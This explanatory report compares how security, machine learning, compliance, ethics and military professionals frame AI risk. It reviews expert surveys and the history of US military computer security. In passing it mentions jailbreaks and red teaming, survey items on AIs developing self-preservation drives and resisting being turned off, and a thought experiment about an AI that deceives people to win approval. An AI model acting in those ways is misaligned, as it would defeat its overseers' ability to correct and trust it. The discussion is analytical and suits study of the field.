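# How professional backgrounds shape the framing of AI risk

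## Five professional communities and what each looks for

People from several professions study and manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and they often describe the dangers of the same system differently. Some worry most about misuse, in which a person uses an AI system for a harmful purpose. Others look for accidents, meaning unintended harm caused by a fault in the system, its use or its surroundings. Still others worry about misalignment, in which a system pursues aims or uses means that its developers or users did not want. Each description points to a different remedy, and governments, companies and funders have to choose among the remedies.

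Five professional communities appear repeatedly in the history of these choices: computer security, machine learning research, compliance, ethics and the military. Members of each community share training, methods, publication venues and standards of evidence, and a person can belong to more than one. Compliance is the work of showing that an organisation follows laws, standards and its own policies.

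In *Threat hunters think about AI risk differently*, an essay for the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, Joseph McNamara describes how governance and security staff look at a hospital's purchase of software to help decide which patients to see first. Governance staff ask about privacy notices, the vendor contract, human oversight and legal duties. Security staff ask what happens if an attacker manipulates the inputs so that the rankings slowly get worse, how the hospital would notice, and which records would reveal misuse or a leak of patient data.

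Both groups want a human to oversee the software, but they check for different things. The EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, and a governance team can point to the clinician who reviews each ranking. McNamara wants to know whether that clinician has the time and attention to disagree. In clinical work, McNamara reports, staff can absorb AI suggestions so smoothly that "the recommendation becomes the decision". The essay also cites a 2024 survey in which security operations centres ignored 62% of their alerts and analysts' accuracy fell by 40% after extended shifts, though these figures support the concern about hospitals only by analogy. McNamara has worked as a nurse practitioner for 20 years and also as a threat hunter (someone who searches networks for hidden intruders) at US Army Cyber Command, so it is hard to tell which career led to this concern.

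### Frames and jurisdictions

Communication scholars call this way of describing a problem a frame. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. People use a frame to do up to four things: define a problem, name its cause, judge it morally and recommend a remedy. In Entman's example, American reporters during the Cold War identified a foreign civil war as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and endorsed US support for the other side.

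A security specialist's frame for the hospital software can include a problem, a cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. The problem is that somebody could tamper with the ranking, and the cause is an attacker plus an unguarded input. The judgment is that a hospital that leaves the input unguarded is careless with its patients, and the remedy is for the hospital to monitor the system. For a compliance officer, the problem is a legal duty that the hospital has not met, or cannot prove it has met. The cause is a missing procedure, management is responsible, and the remedy is a written procedure and an audit. A single text need not include all four elements. McNamara's essay, for instance, attributes missed alerts to working conditions and blames nobody.

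What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the certain option was "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When the same option was described as 400 deaths, 22% chose it. But Entman warns that a frame in a text may not influence readers, because their existing beliefs affect what they notice. A report full of security language is therefore weak evidence that security thinking drove a decision.

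People can frame AI risk differently even when they agree on current facts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to identify the premises behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On whether AI threatens human existence, optimists and pessimists disagreed about causes and forecasts, but seldom about current facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the present state of the technology, but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Definitions and values played a larger part in arguments about AI companions. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers argue as they do, so their findings don't tie the disagreement to anyone's profession.

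In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argues that professions compete for jurisdiction, the recognised right to handle a class of problems. They base their claims on specialised knowledge with which they can "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it" (quoted in Waring and Martin, *Muscling in and Making Space*, 2025). Abbott calls these steps diagnosis, inference and treatment. Professionals need inference when the diagnosis does not point plainly to a treatment. *Integrating care for neurodevelopmental disorders by unpacking control* gives the example of an engineer who has to mend a broken bridge and does new calculations instead of handing over the blueprint from the last repair.

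Diagnosis and treatment correspond roughly to Entman's problem, cause and remedy. Abbott adds that the group whose diagnosis prevails also gets the work. If the hospital's managers decide that the main danger of the triage software is tampering, the security team can expect the budget, but if they decide it is unfair ranking, the money may go to auditors or to researchers who study bias.

Such a contest can also end in a partial win. Waring and Martin interviewed 36 people at nine hospitals in a study of geriatricians in England's health service who wanted a larger role in the surgical care of older patients. The geriatricians gained some of that role by showing that they could reduce medical risks, but surgeons and anaesthetists kept the core decisions and gave up mainly peripheral tasks they valued less. An ethicist or a security specialist who joins an AI project could face the same limit.

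Abbott's theory has two limits when applied to AI. It helps to predict where professions will fight over a problem but not who will win, as a later review, also called *The system of professions*, points out. Also, most people who build AI do not belong to a profession in the strict sense. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) compares AI developers with doctors, who can lose their licence, and finds that developers face no comparable sanction and lack a long shared history or an agreed set of aims. Jurisdiction over AI risk therefore consists mostly of grants, jobs, contracts and legal mandates.

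### How the five communities differ

The communities differ first in their threat models, which specify what to protect, from whom or what, and what the attacker or failure can do. They also differ in vocabulary, the evidence they accept and the remedies they favor. The entries below describe tendencies, and members of every community vary widely.

| Community | Usual threat model | Characteristic words | Accepted evidence | Preferred remedy |
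|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | An adversary who adapts and looks for the weakest point | Attack, vulnerability, exploit, integrity | One attack that works | Monitoring, access controls, patches |
| Machine learning research | Data unlike the training data, or a badly specified objective | Robustness, distribution shift, calibration, alignment | Error rates on test data | Better data and training methods |
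| Compliance | The organisation breaks a rule, or cannot show that it kept it | Control, accountability, oversight, audit | Documents and audit records | Policies, assigned duties, audits |
| Ethics | An institution harms particular groups and nobody answers for it | Fairness, bias, power, affected communities | Unequal outcomes between groups; accounts from those affected | Redesign, legal accountability, limits on use |
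| Military testing | Failure or enemy action under the conditions of actual use | Hazard, severity, likelihood, mission | Trials and risk assessments for stated conditions | Design changes, limits on where and how to use the system |

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) expresses the contrast between security and much of machine learning research mathematically. Work on accidental failure usually treats risk as an average. A researcher picks the model's parameters θ to minimise the expected loss E[L(θ, x)], where L measures how wrong the output is and the inputs x come from a fixed distribution. Security work treats risk as a game against an opponent. The defender picks θ to minimise the expected value of max L(θ, x + δ), where δ ranges over every change the attacker can make to the input. A fault that would occur by chance once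 in a million uses can occur every time if an attacker controls the inputs that trigger it.

Suppose one odd combination of symptom codes makes a hospital's triage software rank a heart attack patient last. A machine learning researcher would ask how often patients arrive with that combination and, if the answer is almost never, might work on more common errors instead. The researcher would also ask whether the training data came from similar hospitals, whether accuracy holds up in a bad flu season, and whether the software is right nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence. A security specialist would ask who can enter the codes, because someone could enter that combination on purpose.

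The two standards of evidence also explain some arguments in which the sides seem to talk past each other. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to ignore its safety training. Critics of jailbreak research say that the resulting bomb-making advice is too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues reply on behalf of the security view that the guardrail itself needs protecting, so breaking it is a failure whatever the model then produces. However, they distinguish safety goals from security goals rather than one profession from another, and many machine learning researchers work on attacks. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, complains more broadly that AI engineers think about the technology first and the risk second. It argues that engineers underestimate the danger when they ignore the motives of malicious users and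 overestimate it when they ignore the friction that slows change in society.

An ethicist would start with the patients, asking who waits longer when the ranking is wrong, whether the hospital's old records show who needed care or only who received it, and whether a patient can challenge the result. These questions can lead to the same fault a security specialist is looking for. Participants in the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) noted that AI vulnerabilities can resemble algorithmic bias more than ordinary software flaws, and the report urged security researchers to learn from fairness researchers' studies of poor data and design choices.

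The closest guide to what a military tester looks for is MIL-STD-882E, a US Defense Department standard for system safety. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, recommends building AI risk assessment on it, but writes as a safety engineer and does not survey military practice. Khlaaf distinguishes three terms that AI researchers often use interchangeably. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, a risk is that hazard weighed by its severity and probability, and a threat is a security term for an event that could affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Khlaaf also borrows an idea from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which describes the specific conditions in which a system should work properly.

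A tester with this training would ask which conditions the hospital software was built for, and then what it does when the network fails or a train crash brings in 200 patients at once. Khlaaf adds that a system can cause harm while doing what its owners want. Software instructed to shorten the average wait might do so but leave a few patients with complicated cases waiting for hours. An assessor can put an ethicist's concern into the same format. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the hazard is a language model whose text is biased against some groups, the severity is "critical", and the likelihood is between one in a thousand and one in ten.

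These communities overlap. Of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 163 claimed expertise in AI systems' lack of transparency and 155 in failures of governance, so at least 46 must have claimed both. In another of the study's counts, 103 of the experts were in AI security.

### Training, selection and incentives

People's backgrounds could be linked to their views of AI in several ways, all of which could produce the same pattern in a survey. Training may teach people what to notice. A threat hunter, for example, may learn from years of watching intruders to ask who could abuse a system. People may also differ before they start training, if those who already distrust institutions choose ethics and those who enjoy breaking things choose security. Later, employers and funders may reward some descriptions of a problem over others.

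Economists have tried to separate training from selection in their own students, who have a reputation for selfishness. Marginal Revolution's *Does studying economics make you more selfish?* (2023) reproduces the abstract of a study that compared changes in students' attitudes across four microeconomics courses. The study found no discernible effect on self-interest, whatever the course taught, so selection is a likely source of any difference. *Economics students*, by Espín Martín, Correa Gómez and Ruiz Villaverde, found that students' preferences lead them to choose economics, but their training shapes their beliefs. If AI is similar, a security course might change what people expect attackers to do without changing how much they care about harm.

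Employers can matter independently of training. *Politics and scientific expertise*, a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste, found that life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did. It also found that, whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state and local government saw greater risks than those who worked for federal organisations or private laboratories, or as business consultants. The survey measured associations, so cautious scientists may simply have avoided certain employers.

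Causes are harder to separate in the evidence about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that AI experts who knew more concepts from AI safety, the field that studies accidents, misalignment and catastrophic risk, tended to worry more. Reading about the field may have made them worry, or they may have read about it because they were already worried. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that computer scientists were the largest group among academics who wrote Swedish newspaper opinion pieces, but they wrote none of the articles on long-term risk, most of which were by mathematicians, economists and philosophers. Training, selection or the rewards of each field could explain this.

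Funding rules show the incentives more clearly. Qi and colleagues compare two American programmes. The National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, while one at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for defences against attacks on AI. A researcher who found the odd symptom codes in the hospital software would have reason to call them a reliability problem when applying to the first programme and an attack when applying to the second. But *Measuring the Machine* (2026) treats financial interests as only one contributor to the split between AI safety and AI ethics, alongside different habits of thought.

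### The test for each case

Because the same outcome can have several causes, a claim that a professional frame shaped a decision about AI has to survive four questions:

1. Which rival frames existed at the time, and who held them?
2. Which one won money or authority, such as grants, contracts, posts or legal force?
3. What risk did people neglect? A neglected risk is one that somebody had pointed out at the time, that received little money or authority, and that later proved to matter.
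4. What else could explain the result, such as commercial interest, politics or the limits of what was technically feasible?

Medical devices show how these questions apply to a real case. American manufacturers already had to manage safety risks under the Food and Drug Administration's quality rules. Qi and colleagues report that the agency still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure that vendors considered cybersecurity, and that Congress passed a legal requirement in 2022. The rival frames were accidental failure and deliberate attack, and regulation covered accidents years before it covered attacks. The delay could be explained by a professional habit of thinking about accidents, or by the technology, if earlier devices had few network connections for an attacker to use. Deliberate attack would count as a neglected risk only if somebody had warned of it before 2014, received little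 support, and later turned out to be right.

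## Surveys that compare occupations on AI risk

Few surveys ask people in several occupations the same questions about AI risk. The most direct attempt is Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which compares AI safety researchers, academics and industry staff. Larger surveys mostly compare experts with the public, cover a single professional community, or report one combined result for all their experts.

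### Field's survey of AI experts

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was a fellow.

Field first asked how well respondents knew eight technical terms, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four came from ordinary machine learning, such as logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The other four came from AI safety:

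- the alignment problem, or how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests
- scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems that are more capable than they are
- instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running
- coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed

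Respondents then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on Vael Gates's 42 interviews with AI experts, and used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety. Some statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

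| Statement (shortened) | All who agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
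| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

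The safety researchers differ sharply from the other two groups on whether catastrophic risks are overstated and whether people can always turn AIs off. Academics and industry staff never differ by more than half a point. All three groups tend to reject the idea that safety work wastes time, and industry staff reject it most firmly. Field describes support for the welfare of AI systems as similar across the groups, but the safety researchers' mean is a point higher than the academics'.

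Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone can think the warnings are exaggerated and still want researchers to work on the problem.

After the first ratings, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, then asked for the ratings again. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article on blocking malicious uses of AI, served as a baseline because it mentions neither AGI nor threats to human existence. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the data were too weak to show that the readings had any effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per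 reading, so the survey could easily have missed a modest change.

### Two clusters of belief

Field groups the answers into two worldviews. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also tend to want AGI sooner and to know less about AI safety. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and want more precaution. Respondents who want AGI "soon" rated the statement that people can turn AIs off at 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never want anyone to build AGI.

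The two views favor different remedies. If AI is a tool, an off switch and careful users may be enough, but if it can act on aims of its own, developers need to know how to control it before they build it. However, Field identified the clusters from correlations between answers, and these correlations could arise even if most people held a mixture of the two views.

To interpret this divide, Field uses a contrast that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt drew in *More Is Different for AI* (2022). In what Steinhardt calls the engineering approach, researchers start from present and past systems and look for problems that are already serious, or that are minor now but likely to grow. Those who take the philosophy approach consider the limiting case of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible with current technology, such as Nick Bostrom's paperclip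 maximizer, an imagined AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. Steinhardt writes that the two approaches lead to "wildly different predictions" about the main risks and how to address them.

If a chatbot flatters its users, someone taking the engineering approach might measure whether larger models flatter more, and then change the training data. Someone taking the philosophy approach might ask what a far more capable system would do if it valued approval above everything else, and whether it would deceive people to get it.

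These are ways of reasoning, and people in the same occupation can use either. Steinhardt, replying to a critic of his post *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, guessed that machine learning researchers by default rely on 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy when they make predictions, and recommended something closer to half and half. Field's respondents with the "agent" view knew more safety theory and were less likely to work in engineering roles, which fits the contrast. But Field asked respondents what they believed and which terms they knew, not how they had reached their conclusions.

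### How far the survey supports its conclusions

The occupational groups are small. Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% did something else. These percentages fit 86 people, including 57 academics, 14 people in industry and eight safety researchers, so about 25 of the 111 respondents seem to have given no occupation. Apparently only seven safety researchers rated the statements, because all nine of their means are multiples of one seventh. The 1.57 for "overstated", for example, is 11 divided by 7. If one of the seven had answered "strongly agree" instead of "strongly disagree", the mean would have risen by 0.57.

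Even so, the largest gaps are probably not due to chance. Answers to the "overstated" statement had a standard deviation of 1.19 across the whole sample. On that basis, the 1.70-point gap between safety researchers and academics is about three and a half times its standard error (the typical size of a gap due to chance alone). The 0.30-point gap between academics and industry staff is smaller than its standard error, so the survey gives no good reason to think those two groups differ.

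A more serious problem is that most of the safety researchers came from the ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey, so their answers may reflect that programme more than the views of safety researchers in general. People outside the fellowship chose whether to reply, and the consent form told them the survey was about AI safety. Field acknowledges that people already interested in the subject may have been more likely to take part.

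The paper's abstract also misstates how many experts had heard of the term "instrumental convergence". It gives the share as 21%, but in the results section 21% is the share who knew the term "well" or "fairly well". A table shows that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of the term, and the true figure is higher if some of the 63% had too. The discussion section repeats the abstract's mistake.

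Many respondents were also unfamiliar with specialised ideas from machine learning itself. For example, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a way to model variables that depend on each other. Respondents did know less about safety terms, and 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight.

Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety expressed more concern in several answers. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. The paper's conclusion describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Occupation may explain part of the link, since safety researchers knew the terms and were also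 the most worried.

Field suggests that much scepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity with the research. The survey cannot show this, because concern may equally have led people to the research, and Field measured each person's familiarity only once. The randomly assigned readings could have provided better evidence about cause, but a passage that takes less than five minutes to read is a weak substitute for familiarity with the research.

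*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* gives some reason to doubt Field's explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were sceptical and people who were concerned about AI risk, including domain experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Participants each spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, yet they still disagreed. The institute called this moderate evidence against the idea that a lack of engagement or understanding explains the dispute. However, it grouped people by belief, so the result does not show whether occupation mattered.

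### Larger surveys and what they compare

The MIT-led study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* had 272 expert participants, more than twice as many as Field's survey. Between September and November 2025, they assessed 24 risks over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments added no further safeguards. Catastrophes included events with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest probability, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%.

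The main results do not divide the experts by discipline or employer. The 14 sectors they cover, including finance and national security, are those that AI might harm rather than those in which the experts worked. Of the experts whose employer the study lists, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and nine at leading AI companies. The data are public, so other researchers may be able to compare these groups, although the smallest are about the size of Field's group of safety researchers.

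Areas of expertise are a poor substitute for occupations. The average expert claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks, and for most questions rated only those risks. The group that judged discrimination therefore only partly overlapped with the group that judged cyberattacks. A higher score for one risk could mean that the risk is worse or that its specialists are more easily alarmed. According to the study, experts may be especially concerned about their own areas.

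One question avoids this problem because all the experts could choose their top three concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5%. People's overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but 20th by severity. The study suggests that risks outside an expert's own field may be more noticeable, or that experts care about things the severity scale misses. A comparison of occupations would also work best with first-round answers, because experts could move towards each other's views in later rounds.

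The best comparison of ethical values is between AI practitioners and the American public. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 743 people chosen to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks, such as labelling data) and 175 AI practitioners. Respondents picked the five most important values from a list of 12. They also rated values for particular systems, such as one that predicts disease or one that recommends films, and chose between values that conflicted.

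Among the public, 76% put safety in their top five values, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners were less likely than the public to choose safety and performance and more likely to choose fairness, dignity and inclusiveness. But when they considered particular systems, practitioners rated most values, including fairness, as less important than the public did, so ranking fairness above other values does not necessarily mean caring more about it than the public does.

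Jakesch and colleagues also tested whether other characteristics could explain the differences. Women and black respondents rated the values higher, and their underrepresentation among the practitioners explained about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings. Some 52% of practitioners called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and this explained about 27% of the difference in how the groups judged fairness. After the researchers adjusted for demographics, politics and experience, practitioners still rated five of seven values lower than the public did, but their preference for fairness over performance was no longer statistically significant.

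The remaining differences may not come from professional training. Familiarity with machine learning did not predict different priorities, but people familiar with user research, the study of how people use products, rated most values higher. That could be because of the work itself or because of who chooses it. The practitioners were also an unusual sample, since 156 of the 175 answered an open call on Twitter and the other 19 came from mailing lists at one large technology company.

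*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey of 111 national security practitioners, conducted between April and July 2026. They included military officers, civilian officials and technical experts, and 87% had worked for the US government. The survey came from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

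When ranking the top threats, 72% of these practitioners named misuse by adversaries and 51% named automated disinformation, which fits the security habit of looking for an opponent. However, 39% named humans gradually ceding agency to AI, the same share that named security vulnerabilities in AI systems. The median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. People in the same broad profession therefore disagreed widely about a risk more often associated with AI safety researchers.

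The 72% cannot be compared directly with the 26.8% of Delphi experts who chose weapons and cyberattacks. The Delphi experts chose from 24 risks of all kinds, while Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about threats to US national security, which makes respondents think of adversaries whatever their job. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also group cyber specialists, nuclear experts and military planners together in their headline results.

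The form of a survey question can affect the answers as much as its subject does. Most of Field's respondents agreed with the statement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, more than 4,000 researchers instead answered an open question about what worried them most, and the centre concluded that existential threat was not the main concern.

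Other surveys treat AI experts as a single group and compare them with the public. ASIS International's *Pew AI Research* describes a survey of 1,013 American experts and 5,410 members of the public, in which the experts were much more confident about AI's effects. In Germany, a team at RWTH Aachen University surveyed 119 specialists and 1,100 citizens. The specialists saw AI as more useful and less dangerous, according to osna.fm's *Expert Consensus Suggests AI Risks Are Undervalued Compared to Public Concern*. These differences could reflect technical knowledge, a financial stake in AI, or the tendency of people who dislike a technology to avoid careers in it.

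### Comparisons that are still missing

No published survey appears to give separate results for security specialists, lawyers, military officers and ethicists on the same questions about AI risk. Narrower research includes interviews with data scientists about attacks on models and an experiment on whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a forecasting project, comes closest in design to a survey that compares occupations on AI risk. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers, but its questions were about AI in science and medicine. Differences between these groups were small in the panel's early results. A later wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic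 backsliding, so it is a more promising place to look for differences over risk. However, the panel has no separate groups for security, law, the military or ethics.

A survey that filled this gap would need much larger groups than Field's. If answers on a five-point scale vary as much as they did there, researchers need about 90 people in each occupation for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. To separate the effects of training from those of selection, they would also have to question people before they enter a profession and again some years later, as researchers have tried to do in the studies of economics students.

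## Secrecy and integrity in US military computer security, 1967 to the 1990s

Surveys can show that professions describe AI risk differently, but they can't show what happens when one description becomes dominant. The best-documented case comes from computer security, before modern AI. From the late 1960s, the US military paid for most research in the field, and it mainly wanted to stop secrets from leaking. Banks and other businesses cared more about integrity, meaning that nobody changes data improperly or without authority. The military's priority shaped two decades of research, a government standard and several very secure products that hardly anyone bought.

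### Shared computers and hostile users

Most computers of the early 1960s ran one job at a time. Users handed in punched cards and came back later for the results, so an agency could protect classified work by locking the machine in a vault. Time-sharing ended this arrangement by letting several people use one computer at once from separate terminals, with their programs and data side by side in its memory.

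MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace the military's concern to 1967, when Bernard Peters spoke at a computing conference. Peters worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government communications, and he told designers to treat users' programs as hostile. Some commercial machines already stopped one program from overwriting another's memory, but not from reading it. Peters considered both protections equally important for classified data. The emphasis on secrecy therefore began as a response to products that guarded only against damage.

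In the same period a defence contractor proposed to sell time on a computer that it also used for a classified aircraft project, and the Defense Department realised that it had no policy for this. It set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The group's report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), proposed extending the rules for paper documents to computers. Each user, terminal and file would be labelled with a security level (unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret), and users could read only files at or below their own level. The first page also mentions users who want to preserve the integrity of their data and programs, but the Department had asked about protecting classified information. The report stayed classified until 1975, so most of industry could not read it.

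The Air Force wanted shared machines anyway. Its Military Airlift Command mostly carried unclassified cargo but occasionally flew secret missions, and it wanted staff without clearances to use the computer that handled both. Lipner (2015) recalls in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that Ware's task force had in effect told such commands they could not have the systems they needed. In 1972 Air Force Major Roger Schell commissioned another panel to find a solution.

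*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that panel's findings. The panel blamed the designers of commercial systems for assuming a "benign environment" in which any violation was an accident. Its own threat model was a malicious user who writes a program to exploit a flaw in the operating system. The panel estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because it could not mix classifications on one computer and had to, for example, run separate machines or clear every user to the highest level. It proposed an $8 million research programme. Several panel members worked for organisations that later received research money, including the MITRE Corporation, the System Development Corporation and Case Western Reserve University, so they had an interest in the conclusion as well as expertise.

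### Tiger teams and the case for proof

The military and its contractors tested systems with "tiger teams", groups of specialists who tried to defeat the security controls. Anderson noted that every known attempt had succeeded. Even so, the panel doubted that tiger teams could certify a system, because a team might fail to break in for lack of skill or imagination, and only a successful break-in proves anything about whether flaws exist.

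In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls that researchers also used break-ins to create demand for their work when funding was short. The System Development Corporation, where Schaefer worked at the time, sold break-in tests, hoping clients would then pay to rebuild their systems. Some clients did not believe the results until they watched a remote user take over their computer. Most clients wanted a quick patch, and the patches generally introduced new flaws that made the next break-in easier.

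Tiger teams were an early form of what companies now call red teaming, a name that comes from war games. AI developers use red teaming to look for ways around a model's safeguards.

Schell concluded from the break-ins that designers of Air Force systems would have to prove mathematically that no attack could work, because testers could never try every attack.

### The security kernel and the Bell–LaPadula model

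The Anderson panel adopted Schell's idea of a security kernel, a small core of the operating system that checks every request to use a file or device. The kernel had to be tamper-proof, impossible for any program to bypass, and possible to analyse and test completely. MITRE built a demonstration kernel with about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions. Keeping the kernel small also gave fewer programmers a chance to plant a secret way in.

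Before they could prove a kernel secure, researchers needed an exact definition of security. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE developed one with Air Force money. Their model divides a system into subjects, which are people and the programs running on their behalf, and objects, such as files. If L(x) is the security level of x, the two main rules are:

- No reading up: a subject s can read an object o only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
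- No writing down: if a subject can read object a and alter object b at the same time, then L(b) ≥ L(a).

The ban on "writing down" protects against Trojan horses, programs that openly do a useful job while secretly doing something harmful. Suppose a payroll officer with secret clearance runs an overtime program that a spy has tampered with. The program can read the secret payroll file because the officer can. When it tries to copy the file into an unclassified one, where the spy can collect it, the kernel blocks the copy. Security staff could trust a cleared officer not to copy a paper document into the wrong folder, but they could not trust every program the officer ran.

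Bell and LaPadula also proved that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and every permitted change leads from one secure state to another. They called this the Basic Security Theorem. The proof is by induction, so a designer can check each kind of change once instead of checking every possible sequence of events. In 1979 Schell told an Air Force audience that a kernel design that followed such a model was "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never imagined.

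Now suppose a clerk in the same office has only confidential clearance. The ban on reading up stops the clerk from opening the secret payroll file, but neither rule stops the clerk from altering it. The ban on writing down does not apply, because secret is a higher level than confidential. The clerk could add an instruction to raise their own pay by $500 a month without leaking any secrets or breaking either rule.

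The full model also includes a table of individual permissions, which the file's owner could use to deny the clerk access. But the table only controls who may change the file. The model cannot detect a false salary if the payroll officer is dishonest or makes a typing error. Researchers at MITRE modelled integrity in the 1970s, but MacKenzie and Pottinger find that it never became as prominent a concern as secrecy.

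In 1985, John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory questioned whether the theorem guaranteed even secrecy. He imagined "System Z", which responds to any request by lowering every user and file to the lowest security level. With everything at one level, nobody can read up or write down, so the theorem still holds even though the system no longer keeps any file secret. Researchers disagreed about whether this refuted the model, but it showed that a system could be proved secure and still disclose secrets.

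### Early attempts at formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. Military and intelligence agencies funded much of the early American work on it, but unevenly. Some senior Air Force officials believed industry would solve any problem worth solving, and Schell's main project lost its funding in 1976. DARPA and the NSA kept other projects going.

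In 1973 SRI International, a research institute in California, began to design a "Provably Secure Operating System". Its specification filled 400 pages. After seven years the team suggested that the initials might better stand for "potentially secure operating system", because most of the proof remained to be done. At the University of California, Los Angeles, another group verified 35% to 40% of a kernel and never finished. The Defense Department ordered a secure network called Autodin II under a contract that relied on formal specification but didn't define it adequately. The parties went to court over what the term meant, and the department cancelled the network in 1982.

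Part of the difficulty was that a useful computer needs some software that violates the rules. A program that manages a printer must read top secret documents and also send unclassified ones to print, which violates the ban on writing data to a lower classification level. Designers had to exempt such programs as "trusted subjects" and then prove separately that the programs would not mix the levels.

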